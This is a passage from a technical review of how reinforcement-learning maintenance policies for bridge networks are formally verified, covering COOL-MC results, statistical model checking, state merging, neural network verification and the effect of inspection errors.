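How much smaller the chain is than the full model depends on how much the policy controls. The table compares the bridges with two of the test problems from 2022: a taxi that has to deliver passengers before it runs out of fuel, and an agent that has to avoid two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid.

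| Model | States, full model | States, chain | Transitions, full model | Transitions, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 |
| Obstacles | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 |
| Three bridges | 156,579 | 27,856 | 50,915,203 | 227,468 |

Fixing the policy removes many states in the taxi problem, because the taxi ends up following only a few routes. It removes few in the obstacle problem, because the policy does not control the obstacles and nearly every combination of positions stays possible. The reduction for the bridge network falls between these two. The policy determines the repairs, but deterioration still spreads the network over many combinations of ratings. The number of states falls by a factor of about 6, and the number of transitions falls by a factor of more than 200 because the chain keeps only one of up to 63 affordable actions in each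 state.

The smaller chain saves memory but not necessarily time. *MC PIA*, the documentation for an older version of COOL-MC, says that the tool takes longer than Storm alone to build a model but uses less memory. On an 8 GB laptop, Storm ran out of memory on the full obstacle model. COOL-MC built the chain for that model in about 52 minutes, and Storm then checked it in under four minutes. For the bridges, building and checking together took less than a minute per question.

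### The results

Gross computed the probability of four events over the 20 years. He also used Storm to solve the full model and find the lowest probability that any policy could achieve.

| Event | Trained policy | Best possible | States in chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bridge fails (rating 0) | 3.55% | 0 | 27,856 |
| A bridge becomes critical (2 or lower) | 11.9% | 0 | 13,766 |
| A bridge becomes poor | 36.2% | 0 | 5,174 |
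| The budget reaches zero | 0.0001% | 0 | 27,033 |

Gross describes the failure probability as "slightly above the theoretical minimum of 0%". A minimum of 0% means that some policy never loses a bridge in this model on the same budget, so all of the trained policy's failure risk is avoidable. A reviewer could reasonably ask why training didn't find a safer policy. The zero for the budget is less informative, because a policy that never repairs anything also achieves it.

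An owner could also object that the neural network is unnecessary if Storm can compute a policy with no failures. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) addresses the related question of why anyone would use COOL-MC on a model that PRISM or Storm can check directly. Two of its answers are that COOL-MC automates the labelling of states, and that it can analyze a policy without building the full model, which matters when the full model no longer fits in memory. The three-bridge study is best read as a trial on a network small enough to compare the trained policy with the ideal result. An owner with 100 bridges would have the trained policy's result but no ideal result to compare it with.

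A failed bridge also counts as critical and poor, so the first three rows all include every history that ends in failure. Dividing 3.55 by 11.9 shows that the network loses a bridge in about 30% of the histories in which any bridge becomes critical. Dividing 11.9 by 36.2 shows that about a third of the histories with a poor bridge also have a critical one. Gross reads the 36.2% as bridges "transiently" visiting poor condition under a policy that tolerates moderate deterioration before it intervenes. But the probability of reaching a condition doesn't show whether the bridge recovers, and these ratios suggest that the intervention often comes too late or is too weak. The ratios also understate the problem, because a bridge that becomes critical in year 19 has little time left to fail before the run ends.

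The 3.55% is an average over 27 equally likely combinations of starting ratings, from three bridges at 7 to three bridges at 9. The backward calculation produces a figure for each combination, and these would be worth publishing. Gross and his colleagues did map the result for every position in one of the 2022 test problems, in which an agent crosses a slippery frozen lake. They found that a single slip at one point reduced the chance of reaching the goal to 76%. An owner whose bridges are rated 5 today would have to build a new chain from those ratings, because the existing chain includes ratings of 5 only in later years, when less than the full 20-year period remains.

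The result is precise but may not be accurate. Apart from the stay-cable values for ratings 4 to 7, Gross set the deterioration rates himself. A bridge has to pass through ratings 3, 2 and 1 before it reaches 0, so the failure probability depends directly on rates that are not based on data.

### Comparison with structural reliability targets

A failure probability of 3.55% for three bridges over 20 years corresponds to about 6.0×10⁻⁴ per bridge per year, or a one-year reliability index of about 3.2. The table compares these values with some targets that structural engineers use.

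| One-year target | Acceptable probability | Trained policy's risk relative to target |
|---|---|---|
| JCSS, low consequences, large cost of safety | 9.7×10⁻⁴ | 0.6 times |
| JCSS, medium consequences, large cost of safety | 4.8×10⁻⁴ | 1.2 times |
| JCSS, high consequences, large cost of safety | 1.1×10⁻⁴ | 6 times |
| JCSS, high consequences, normal cost of safety | 5.4×10⁻⁶ | 110 times |
| EN 1990, medium consequences | 1.3×10⁻⁶ | 460 times |

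The policy would meet only the most lenient target, meant for structures whose failure has minor consequences. The yearly average also understates the risk in later years, because no bridge can fail in the first six. Over the remaining 14, the yearly risk averages about 8.6×10⁻⁴.

The comparison shows that passing the 5% limit is weak evidence of structural safety. It does not show that the policy would be unsafe on real bridges, because the rates are artificial and a rating of 0 is not the event the targets refer to. If someone repeated the calculation with measured rates and got a similar number, they would still have to explain how a rating of 0 relates to a collapse and what prevents it from leading to one.

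### Whether the policy spends conservatively

According to the last row of the results, the policy uses up its budget in about one 20-year run out of 850,000. Gross concludes that it has learned a conservative spending strategy. He repeated the calculation with budgets of 9 and 11 units per cycle, without retraining the network, and the probability of running out fell as the budget grew. He takes this as confirmation that the policy behaves sensibly.

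| Budget per cycle | Probability that the budget ever reaches zero | Units left after two years of 4-unit work |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.02×10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| 10 | 1.17×10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| 11 | 4.69×10⁻⁷ | 3 |

The last column, which is not in the study, suggests a different explanation. The label "budget_empty" applies only when the remaining budget is exactly zero. In 33.6% of the states in the chain, the network picks the combination from the earlier example, minor maintenance on bridges 1 and 2 and major maintenance on bridge 3, which costs 4 units. After two such years, 2 of the 10 units remain. If the network picks the same work a third time, the owner can't afford it, and the simulator replaces it with doing nothing. The 2 units then stay unused until the next reload, so the label never applies even though the money has, for practical purposes, run out. A policy that chose this work every year could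 carry it out in only about half of the 20 years, yet its probability of an "empty" budget would be zero.

This is an inference from the published rules, and confirming it would require the program code or a log of yearly spending. The 33.6% is a share of states, and the policy may visit some states far more often than others. The published figures allow for a policy that spends 4 units in one year of each cycle and 1 unit in each of the others, which would leave money to spare. The second most common choice, major maintenance on all three bridges, costs 6 units. Together with a 4-unit year it would use up exactly 10, so the figures do imply that the policy almost never carries out both on the same budget.

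Another of Gross's results supports this inference. No state in the chain is labelled as doing nothing on all three bridges, which he takes to mean that the policy always carries out some maintenance. But the probability of an empty budget is slightly above zero, so the chain must contain states with no money left. In those states, doing nothing is the only affordable action, except perhaps in a year when the budget reloads. If the labels recorded the work carried out, some of these states should have the do-nothing label. The labels more likely record the actions the network chose, before the simulator replaced any of them.

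The reward may even have taught the network to choose work it can't afford. The simulator does nothing instead, so the year costs nothing. If the reward is based on the work carried out, the policy would then earn the full point as long as no bridge fails, just as if it had chosen to do nothing. The older documentation, *MC PIA*, warns that a network may pick unavailable actions and offers an optional penalty. For the bridges, Gross describes only the fallback to doing nothing.

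A budget of 8 units would be a better test than 9 or 11, because spending 4 units a year for two years would reduce it to exactly zero. If the policy keeps choosing the same work, the computed probability should rise sharply. It would be more direct to label every state where the network's choice costs more than the remaining budget and compute the probability of ever reaching one.

The answer affects what an owner should do about the 3.55%. If the simulator often cancels repairs, some of the failures may be on bridges the policy had chosen to repair, and it needs to be trained to ration its budget. If the simulator rarely cancels them, the policy is choosing too little maintenance or the wrong kind. Gross also verified the policy together with the fallback. Real engineers who couldn't afford a plan would probably do the most urgent part of it, and the 3.55% doesn't apply to bridges managed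 that way.

### Conditions on the policy

COOL-MC requires discrete states and actions. Condition ratings are already discrete, but a modeller would have to divide a quantity such as crack length or corrosion depth into a limited number of ranges. The policy must also be memoryless, meaning it chooses an action from the current state alone. To let the policy also consider last year's ratings, a modeller would have to add them to the state, which could multiply the number of rating combinations for three bridges by up to 1,000.

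Gross also defines the policy as deterministic, with one fixed action per state, although PPO trains a network that outputs probabilities and draws its actions at random. The version he checked presumably always takes the most probable action. Drawing actions at random can change the risk. Suppose the policy in the three-state example repairs a Poor bridge only 90% of the time and otherwise leaves it alone, which carries the 0.2 chance of failure given earlier. The yearly failure probability of a Poor bridge rises from 0.05 to 0.065, and the three-year risk from Good rises from 1.025% to 1.37%. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) presents a method for checking a policy with its randomness included. It too requires a memoryless policy and discrete states and actions. The owner should use the same version of the policy that was checked.

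All of Gross's results come from a single training run with one random seed. A run with another seed would produce a different network with a different failure probability, so the 3.55% applies to this network, not to PPO or reinforcement learning in general. An owner who retrains the policy, even with the same settings, has to check it again.

At this scale, the check is fast enough to repeat during training. *MC PIA* describes a training mode in which the tool checks the policy at regular intervals and saves a new version only if its failure probability is lower. At the default interval of 100 simulated runs, Gross's training would have needed 100 checks, which would have added about 85 minutes at 51 seconds each.

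## Verifying networks too large to enumerate

Gross's exact check of his three-bridge policy took 51 seconds on a chain of 27,856 states. Each added bridge multiplies the number of states. If each bridge in a 20-bridge network could have any of four ratings in a given year, that year alone would have about 1.1 trillion combinations of ratings, and visiting them at the same speed would take more than 60 years. Other methods can handle such a network, but each gives up part of what the exact check provides.

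### Simulating lifetimes

In *statistical model checking*, a tester simulates the policy many times, counts the failures and draws a conclusion with a stated confidence. The work grows with the number of bridges and years rather than the number of combinations. The method also covers policies that COOL-MC excludes, such as those that remember earlier ratings or act on a belief.

The number of runs follows from a short calculation. If the policy has a probability *p* of failing in one simulated lifetime, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants a policy that breaks the limit to have at most a 5% chance of passing, so

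$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{p}$$

The last step holds for small *p*, because ln(1 − *p*) is then close to −*p* and ln 0.05 is about −3. Each run has to cover the period the limit refers to.

| Limit on the failure probability | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| 5% (Gross's example, three bridges, 20 years) | 59 |
| 7.2×10⁻⁵ (EN 1990, medium consequences, 50 years) | about 42,000 |
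| 8.5×10⁻⁶ (EN 1990, high consequences, 50 years) | about 350,000 |

A policy can meet the limit and still fail this test. Gross's policy, with a failure probability of 3.55%, would get through 59 runs without a failure only 12% of the time. Even a policy with a tenth of the permitted risk would fail the test about one time in four. To allow one failure, a tester needs about 4.7/*p* runs, or 66,000 for the 7.2×10⁻⁵ limit. The tester has to fix the plan in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good invalidates the 95% confidence level.

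Estimating the probability of failure takes far more runs than showing that it is below a limit. At *p* = 7.2×10⁻⁵, only one simulated lifetime in about 14,000 contains a failure, and the others provide little information about how failures happen. An estimate accurate to within 10% would need about 5.3 million runs.

The simulator's speed determines whether running 42,000 histories is practical. Saifullah and colleagues trained their Virginia policy on 1.1 million simulated 20-year histories, which took eight to nine days on a machine with 96 processor cores. At that pace, 42,000 histories would take about eight hours, and probably less without the learning steps. A simulator that runs a detailed structural calculation for every year would be much slower.

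*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs needed by making failures more common in the simulator and then correcting for it. In the three-state example used for the exact check, the yearly probabilities of going from Good to Poor and from Poor to Failed are 0.10 and 0.05, and the three-year risk is 1.025%. Suppose the tester raises both probabilities to 0.5 and lowers the chances of staying in or returning to Good to compensate. A history that goes from Good to Poor to Failed becomes 50 times as common as under the original probabilities, so the tester counts it as 1/50 of a failure. About 41% of the runs end in failure instead of 1%, but the weighted average is still 1.025%. The tester needs about 1/59 as many runs for the same precision.

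If the altered probabilities make an important route to failure too rare, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error may not be visible in the results. Over 50 years, each weight is also a product of many ratios, so a few runs can dominate the average.

A belief-based simulator can also reduce the computation needed. Saifullah and colleagues calculate each year's risk from the failure probability given by the belief, rather than from simulated bridge failures. Averaging these probabilities lets every run contribute to the estimate, although a series of misleading inspections can still be rare enough for the simulations to miss.

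### An earlier check with field data

Engineers checked maintenance policies by simulation before anyone applied such methods to learned policies. In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance of the Electrically Insulated Railway Joint via Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters, Guck and colleagues (2016) studied a joint that electrically separates neighbouring sections of Dutch railway track. The signalling system relies on this separation to detect which section a train is in, and faulty joints fairly often cause disruption.

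An ordinary fault tree traces a system failure back to combinations of component failures. An "and" gate requires all the listed components to fail, while an "or" gate requires only one. The researchers used a *fault maintenance tree*, which adds gradual wear, inspections and repairs. Each component wears in several stages, and an inspection leads to a repair if it finds the component past a set stage. Stoelinga, one of the researchers, and her colleagues translate such trees into timed models and simulate them with a statistical model checker to estimate reliability and cost.

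The wear rates came from incident databases and interviews with experts at several companies, and the resulting model predicted the number of joint failures well. The study found that the existing maintenance policy was close to the cheapest possible. More inspections would have made the joints more reliable, but they would have cost more than the failures they prevented.

This does not contradict Gross's claim to be first, because the railway policy was a fixed schedule that needed no explanation. But the railway study is considerably stronger evidence about real structures. A bridge owner may never have seen a bridge reach rating 0, while a railway has many similar joints that fail often enough for a researcher to compare the model with the records.

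### Merging states

Another way to shrink a model is *abstraction*, which merges each group of states into one. This loses no information if all the bridges are identical and the policy treats them alike, because only the number of bridges at each rating matters. Ten bridges then have 92,378 combinations instead of 10 billion, and 20 bridges have about 10 million instead of 10²⁰. This would not work for Gross's policy, whose most common choice is minor maintenance on two bridges and major maintenance on the third.

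Merging states that behave differently produces either a bound or an estimate, depending on how the modeller handles the difference. Suppose an untreated bridge rated 6 or 5 has a 20% chance each year of dropping one rating, and a modeller merges the two ratings into "Fair". The table shows the probability of reaching rating 4 within two years.

| Model | Starting at 6 | Starting at 5 |
|---|---|---|
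| Original | 4% | 36% |
| Merged, assuming the worst rating every year | 36% | 36% |
| Merged, assuming the best rating every year | 0% | 0% |
| Merged, assuming half the Fair bridges are at each rating | 19% | 19% |

The worst-case and best-case figures are bounds, so if the worst case meets the safety limit, the original model does too. But the bounds can be too wide to be useful, as they are here for a bridge at rating 6. The 19% is only an estimate, and it is far too high for one starting point and far too low for the other, however precisely the checker computes it.

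Many maintenance models already contain estimates of this kind. *Managing engineering systems with large state and action spaces* models a truss bridge that loses steel to corrosion continuously, but divides the loss into 25 ranges. Condition ratings also merge physical states, since one bridge rated 6 may be closer to a 5 than another. An exact check that uses only the ratings cannot measure the error this merging introduces.

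To obtain a bound, a tester also has to know what the policy does in every state of a merged group. If the neural network repairs a bridge at 5 but waits at 6, the worst-case bound has to allow for both actions. When a group is too large to test the network on every state, the tester has to prove which actions the network can choose within it.

### Proving something about one decision

*Neural network verification* proves that a network's output satisfies a condition for every input in a given region. An owner might want to prove that the policy never chooses to do nothing on bridge 2 when the bridge's rating is 3 or lower and at least 4 budget units remain.

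Many networks use neurons that output max(0, *x*), where *x* is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs. A verifier can propagate ranges of values through such a network. For example, if a neuron computes *h* = max(0, 4 − *c*), where *c* is the condition rating, then *h* lies between 1 and 4 for ratings from 0 to 3. If the network scores "repair" as 2*h* and "nothing" as 1.5, the score for repair is at least 2, so the network always chooses repair for these ratings.

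Now suppose the score for "nothing" is *h* + 0.5. It ranges from 1.5 to 4.5, which overlaps with repair's range of 2 to 8, so the ranges alone don't show which score is higher. Repair still scores higher everywhere in the region, because the difference between the scores is *h* − 0.5, which is at least 0.5. To prove this, a verifier has to track how both scores depend on *h*, or split the region into smaller pieces and try again. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) showed that the general problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 neurons of this type.

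Tools have improved a great deal since then. Alpha-beta-CROWN, a verifier that has repeatedly won the field's annual competition since 2021, can handle convolutional networks with millions of parameters, according to its developers. Gross's network has 800,000. But such results usually concern small regions of inputs, such as slight changes to one image. "Bridge 2 is serious" describes a much larger region in a 100-bridge network, because the other 99 bridges can be in any condition.

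An owner of three bridges would not need a verifier. Four ratings for bridge 2, ten for each of the others, 11 budget levels and 20 years give 88,000 inputs, and a computer can run the network on each of them. Checking only these inputs also avoids false alarms about ratings such as 2.5, which a verifier may include in the region although no inspector assigns them.

A proof about one decision does not cover how often that decision arises, whether the repair works or what happens in later years. The policy in the three-state example always repairs a Poor bridge, so it would pass a check of this rule, yet a Good bridge still has a 9.6% chance of failing within 20 years.

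*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) combines the two kinds of analysis. Its method divides the possible states into regions and works out which actions the neural network could take in each. It then builds an MDP whose states are the regions, and a probabilistic model checker computes a bound on the probability of failure within a set number of steps. If the bound is too loose, the method can split the regions further. Bacci and Parker's 2022 paper, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extends the approach to policies that choose actions probabilistically. It uses interval MDPs, in which each transition probability is given as a range.

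This comes closest to what a bridge owner needs, because it bounds failure over time. But the test problems were small control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum. With only three condition bands per bridge, a network of 20 bridges would have about 3.5 billion regions before counting the budget and the year.

### One agent per component

In *Managing engineering systems with large state and action spaces*, Andriotis and Papakonstantinou use one neural network that takes the condition of the whole system as input and outputs separate maintenance action probabilities for each component. In their illustration, five decision-makers with 3, 4, 3, 5 and 3 options have 540 joint actions, but the network needs only 18 outputs. This method assumes that the choices are independent once the state of the system is known.

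They first tested the method on five components, with 1,024 states and 32 joint actions, where they could compute the best policy exactly. The learned policy came within 5% of the optimal cost and chose the same actions about 99% of the time. They then applied it to the truss bridge, which has 25 components and about 1.2×10⁸¹ states. No exact solution exists at that size, so they compared it with four optimised rules that inspect at fixed intervals. The rules cost between 5.8% and 22.3% more, on average over 1,000 simulated 70-year histories. (The paper describes these figures as savings, but measured against the cost of the rules, the savings are 5.4% to 18.2%.)

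In a study that first appeared in 2024, Saifullah and colleagues used separate neural networks that receive information about the shared budget but not the condition of other components. Their Virginia road network has 85 stretches of road and 11 bridges, with about 2×10²⁴⁸ states and 10⁹⁶ joint actions. An earlier version of the method, in which every neural network received information about the whole system, did not train reliably at this size.

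| Policy, starting from intact condition | Cost over 20 years | Cost without the end-of-period charge |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | $4.94 billion | $2.04 billion |
| Optimised condition-based rule | $5.31 billion (+7.5%) | $2.25 billion (+10%) |
| Rule based on state policy | $6.47 billion (+31%) | $3.74 billion (+83%) |

The end-of-period charge depends on the condition in which the policy leaves the network, so it discourages the neglect in the final years that Gross found in his own policy. The gap to the condition-based rule is more informative than the gap to Virginia's procedure, because the researchers lacked some of the data that the procedure uses and had to simplify it.

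The learned policy was cheaper but narrowly missed two of the study's six performance limits. These limits, such as keeping poor bridge decks below 10% of the total deck area, have to hold only on average over the 20 years. Starting from intact condition, 2.68% of interstate lane-miles fell into the worst surface category, against a limit of 2%. Starting from the network's actual condition in 2021, 15.4% of main roads had poor ride quality, against a limit of 15%. The condition-based rule met all six limits from both starting points. In the sample histories that Saifullah and colleagues plot, the learned policy also exceeds some limits near the end of the period, which the 20-year average can hide.

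### The cost of separate decisions

Simple rules are a weak standard of comparison, because a policy can beat them and still be far from the best. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore used systems small enough to solve near-optimally. Each system has four components, and each component has three damage states and its own agent, which can do nothing, inspect or repair. They varied how many components must work for the system to work. If all four are needed, the system has no redundancy, like a road with four bridges in a row. If one is enough, it is like four parallel crossings of the same river.

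The study trained nine algorithms ten times each and estimated the cost of each policy from 100,000 simulated histories. Seven of the algorithms make a separate decision for each component. The *price of decentralization* is the percentage by which such a policy costs more than the near-optimal one. The table uses the best training run of each algorithm. Its middle two averages and the percentages for the simple rule are calculated from the costs in the study.

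| Components needed | Average price | Lowest price | Best simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.3% | about 0% | +22% |
| 3 of 4 | 2.2% | 1.7% | +18% |
| 2 of 4 | 5.6% | 4.1% | +15% |
| 1 of 4 | 10.3% | 6.3% | +39% |

Redundancy makes coordination harder because the right action for one agent depends on what the others do. Suppose two parallel components have both failed, a repair costs 1 and a system failure costs 10. Repairing one is enough, for a total cost of 1. Some algorithms score a joint action by adding up a score for each agent. Averaged over the other agent's possible actions, the total cost is 1.5 if an agent repairs and 5.5 if it waits, so both repair and the total is 2. Bhustali and colleagues prove that this happens whenever failure is expensive enough compared with repair. If the system needs both components, the same method correctly repairs both.

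The true added cost may be higher than the table shows. In the system that needs only one component, the reference policy costs 50.4, but the solver's approximate lower bound on the best possible cost is 43.7. The table also leaves out the less successful training runs. The trend looks solid, since it persisted in systems of two and three components and when the researchers halved the penalty for failure.

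A higher cost does not necessarily mean a higher risk. Some policies wasted money on unnecessary repairs, while others inspected at the wrong times or carried a higher risk of failure. The near-optimal policy for the most redundant system leaves two of the four components to deteriorate towards failure, because maintaining only the other two is cheaper. An owner who considers every bridge a safety matter would need a separate limit for each bridge.

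The Virginia network has redundancy of this kind, since Hampton loses its connection to the south only if three bridges all fail. In that study, each bridge failure also carries a separate penalty, which should reduce the coordination problem. The size of the resulting loss in a network of 96 components is unknown, and Bhustali and colleagues leave the question open.

### Whether anyone has verified the large policies

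None of these studies reports a formal check of a safety property. They all evaluate their policies by average cost in simulation, which doesn't bound the probability of failure.

A statistical check of the Virginia policy looks practical. The JCSS target of 5.4×10⁻⁶ per bridge per year allows a 0.12% chance of any failure among 11 bridges over 20 years, so about 2,500 failure-free histories would be enough, provided the model and the target define failure the same way. The cost estimates for the policy already used 10,000 histories.

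Separate agents could also allow a stronger proof. If each network sees only its own component, a tester can check 96 small models instead of one enormous one. The probability that any component fails is at most the sum of the 96 individual probabilities, even if the failures are related. But the components share a budget, and in the worst case the others have always spent it, so no repair ever takes place and the bound is useless. The owner would first have to reserve some money for each component. The Virginia agents also act on beliefs, so the tester would have to divide those beliefs into ranges and use worst cases to keep the result a bound.

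| Method | Size reached | Kind of guarantee | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check of the induced chain (Gross) | 3 bridges, 27,856 states | Exact probability in the model | The policy is memoryless, and states and actions are discrete |
| Statistical model checking | No fixed limit on states | Limit on the failure probability at a stated confidence, such as 95% | Runs are independent and their number follows a plan |
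| Fault maintenance trees (Ruijters and colleagues) | One type of railway joint | Statistical estimate, compared with failure records | Maintenance follows a fixed schedule and fixed repair thresholds |
| Merging states, worst case (Bacci and Parker) | Small control tasks | Bound on the failure probability over a set number of steps | The analysis covers every action possible in each region |
| Merging states, averages | 25 corrosion ranges for each of 25 truss components | Estimate only | The averages suit the states that actually occur |
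| Neural network verification | Millions of parameters, usually over small regions | Proof about one decision | The region contains every case that matters |
| One agent per component (Saifullah and colleagues) | 96 components, about 2×10²⁴⁸ states | None, only average results in simulation | Separate decisions coordinate well enough |

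## Testing the result against inspection errors and uncertain deterioration rates

The exact check and the simulated lifetimes both assume the model's probabilities are correct. Gross's 3.55% holds only if a bridge rated 6 is actually in that condition and deteriorates as fast as the model assumes. In practice, inspection ratings and estimated deterioration rates contain errors, but a tester can estimate those errors and include them in the calculation.

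### How far inspectors disagree

The main evidence on US condition ratings dates from 2001, when FHWA published *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I*. In that study, 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies carried out ten tasks on seven bridges. Six of the tasks were routine inspections in which they rated the deck, superstructure and substructure. All the inspectors had the same instructions and tools, and none saw earlier reports on the bridges. The researchers compared their ratings with reference ratings from FHWA's own test centre.

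On average, each component received between four and five different ratings. 42% of the ratings matched the reference, 89% came within one point of it, and 99% within two. The reference is itself a judgement, but a component can have only one correct rating, so the disagreement among the ratings is enough to show that at least 48% of them were wrong. *Visual Inspection of Highway Bridges* (Graybeal, Phares and Rolander, 2002) reports that about 68% of ratings were within one point of the average. That is lower than 89% partly because an average such as 5.2 has only two whole ratings within a point of it, while a reference of 5 has three.

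Inspectors also tended to rate components in worse condition too high and those in better condition too low. Six components had a reference rating of 4, the highest rating that still counts as poor. The counts below come from the report's frequency charts.

| Component with a reference rating of 4 | Rated 4 or lower | Rated 5 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Task B, superstructure | 33 | 16 |
| Task B, substructure | 32 | 17 |
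| Task B, deck | 17 | 31 |
| Task C, superstructure | 21 | 28 |
| Task C, deck | 14 | 35 |
| Task E, deck | 21 | 27 |
| All six | 138 (47%) | 154 (53%) |

An owner who repairs components rated 4 or below would have missed these more often than not. The most common rating for the Task C deck was 6. FHWA suspects that a fairly new wearing surface on about a fifth of that deck misled the inspectors.

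These are borderline cases, since an error of one point can turn a 4 into a 5. Inspectors would mistake a bridge at 2 for a fair one much less often. In normal work they also have the previous report, which probably makes successive ratings more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate.

Inspectors can miss cracks even when they examine a bridge up close, and a policy that acts on condition ratings cannot respond to a crack that nobody has reported. *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I* reports that nearly all inspectors noticed general corrosion on one steel superstructure, but on another they found only 3.9% of the crack indications in the welds.

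Newer evidence suggests that inspectors still disagree even when they record finer data. *Quality of element level bridge inspection data* reports field trials in which several inspectors recorded the condition of the same bridge elements. The standard deviation of their results was at least 18% of the average, typically more than 50%, and often more than 100%. In *Investigating Consistency Among Bridge Inspectors Using Simulated Virtual Reality Testbed*, Jahanshahi, Dyke and colleagues (2023) built two virtual bridges for Indiana with nine types of defect and eight inspection tools. Because the designers place the defects, researchers can compare each inspector's report with the exact damage.

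### What one report says about a bridge

The FHWA counts are good enough for a rough belief update. Inspectors rated the six poor components as poor 47% of the time. They gave a rating of 4 or lower 13% of the time to the six components in tasks C, D and E that had a reference rating of 5 or 6.

Suppose that last year's belief gave a bridge a 20% chance of being Poor, that 10% of Fair bridges become Poor each year, and that nobody has repaired it. The chance that it is Poor is now 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 28%. If the inspector reports Fair, the new belief in Poor is

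$$\frac{0.28\times0.53}{0.28\times0.53+0.72\times0.87}\approx 0.19$$

| | Chance that the bridge is Poor |
|---|---|
| Last year | 20% |
| After another year of deterioration | 28% |
| After a report of Fair | 19% |
| After a report of Poor | 58% |

The reassuring report leaves the estimated chance of poor condition roughly where it was a year earlier. A policy that treats inspection ratings as true would act as if that chance had dropped to zero.

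A second report of Fair would reduce the 19% to about 13%, but only if the two inspectors make independent errors. On the Task C deck, 35 of 49 inspectors missed the poor condition, so a second inspector would probably have missed it too. An observation model that uses one error rate for all bridges will give the second report too much weight in such cases.

Engineers often describe crack inspections with a *probability of detection* curve, in which the chance of finding a defect rises with its size. *Optimal Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Components* (Morato, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2020) gives an exponential form, *F₀*(1 − e^(−d/λ)), where *d* is the defect's size, and *F₀* and λ come from experiments. With invented values of *F₀* = 1 and λ = 8 mm, an inspection finds a 4 mm crack 39% of the time and a 16 mm crack 86% of the time. A report of no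 crack is then fairly strong evidence against a large crack but weak evidence against a small one.

### How a verified policy can still leave a poor bridge alone

The Good–Poor–Failed bridge from the exact check shows what such errors do to a proof. Its policy repairs a Poor bridge and leaves a Good one alone, which gives a three-year failure probability of 1.025%. Suppose now that inspectors report half of all Poor bridges as Good. The policy does nothing on those bridges, and an unrepaired Poor bridge has a 0.2 chance of failing and a 0.8 chance of staying Poor. Averaging the two cases gives a new row for Poor:

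| Condition now | Good next year | Poor next year | Failed next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, perfect reports | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Poor, half of reports wrong | 0.40 | 0.475 | 0.125 |

The same backward calculation now gives a three-year risk of 2.97% for a Good bridge, and the 20-year risk rises from 9.6% to 32%. The policy has not changed and the original proof is correct, but the proof applies only to a bridge whose ratings are always right.

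Gross assumed perfect ratings because he lacked data on inspection errors, and he lists this among the limitations of his study. A tester can find out whether his policy tolerates such errors without solving a full POMDP. The network acts only on the current state, so the tester can give it wrong ratings with assumed probabilities and average over the actions it chooses, as in the table above. If each of the three ratings could take five values, the tester would have to run the network on 125 inputs for each true state. That is more work than the published check but still feasible, and the tester could repeat it with mild, moderate and severe error rates, using the FHWA study as a starting point.

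The calculation assumes that inspection errors are independent from year to year. If a new surface hides a bridge's damage, the error persists, and the tester has to add "misleading appearance" to the state.

### Policies that remember earlier reports

A policy that accounts for inspection errors will normally use more than the latest rating. If its memory has a limited number of settings, an exact check is still possible, because each state of the chain can combine a true condition with a memory setting.

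Suppose the policy for the small example repairs the bridge if either this year's or last year's report was Poor. Good and Poor each combine with two possible earlier reports, so the chain has five states including Failed. The three-year risk is 2.91%, only slightly below the 2.97% without memory. The policy already repairs the bridge in the year of a Poor report, so remembering that report rarely helps. Inspecting the bridge twice each year, independently, and repairing it if either report is Poor would reduce the risk to 1.94%.

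Belief-based policies are harder to check because each history of inspection reports can lead to a different belief. With ten possible ratings a year, a single bridge has 10²⁰ possible report histories over 20 years. A tester can merge similar beliefs, but then has to bound the error this introduces or accept that the result is only an estimate.

Finding the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve is harder still. Storm could compute it for an MDP. For a POMDP with no time limit, whether some policy keeps the failure probability below a given value is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can answer correctly for every model. A 20-year limit makes the question answerable in principle, but there are usually too many histories for an exact answer to be practical. An owner can therefore often check a particular finite-memory policy but not find out how much safer another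 policy could be.

Some neural networks take the raw reports as input and never compute a belief. Koutas, Bismut and Straub (2023), in *An investigation of belief-free DRL and MCTS for inspection and maintenance planning*, tested such a network on one deteriorating component with 20 yearly decisions. The network receives each new measurement and the previous action, and keeps information from earlier ones in an internal memory. They compared it with tree search, which plans each decision by simulating many possible futures. The component was simple enough for them to compute a nearly optimal solution from the exact belief.

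Both methods did worse than that solution at every level of measurement error. The network consistently had lower costs than tree search, even though each tree search started from the exact belief. Repeated training runs produced networks with similar costs but very different maintenance policies.

Koutas and his colleagues also found that the network sometimes chose different actions for the same belief, whereas the best policy always chooses the same one. They conclude that the network had not fully learned to infer the component's condition, and recommend using the belief as input whenever it can be computed. A reviewer could then also check whether an action makes sense given the belief. Training without the belief still requires an observation model, because the simulator has to generate realistic measurement errors.

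To check a network of this kind exactly, a tester has to replace its continuous memory with a finite table. The result then applies to the table, so the owner should use the table instead of the original network unless the tester can show that the two always choose the same action.

### Where deterioration rates come from

Analysts usually estimate deterioration rates by counting changes in condition between inspections. If inspectors rated *nᵢ* bridges in condition *i* and found *nᵢⱼ* of them in condition *j* a year later, the estimated transition probability is *nᵢⱼ*/*nᵢ*. For example, if 40 of 1,000 Fair bridges were rated Poor a year later, the estimate is 4%.

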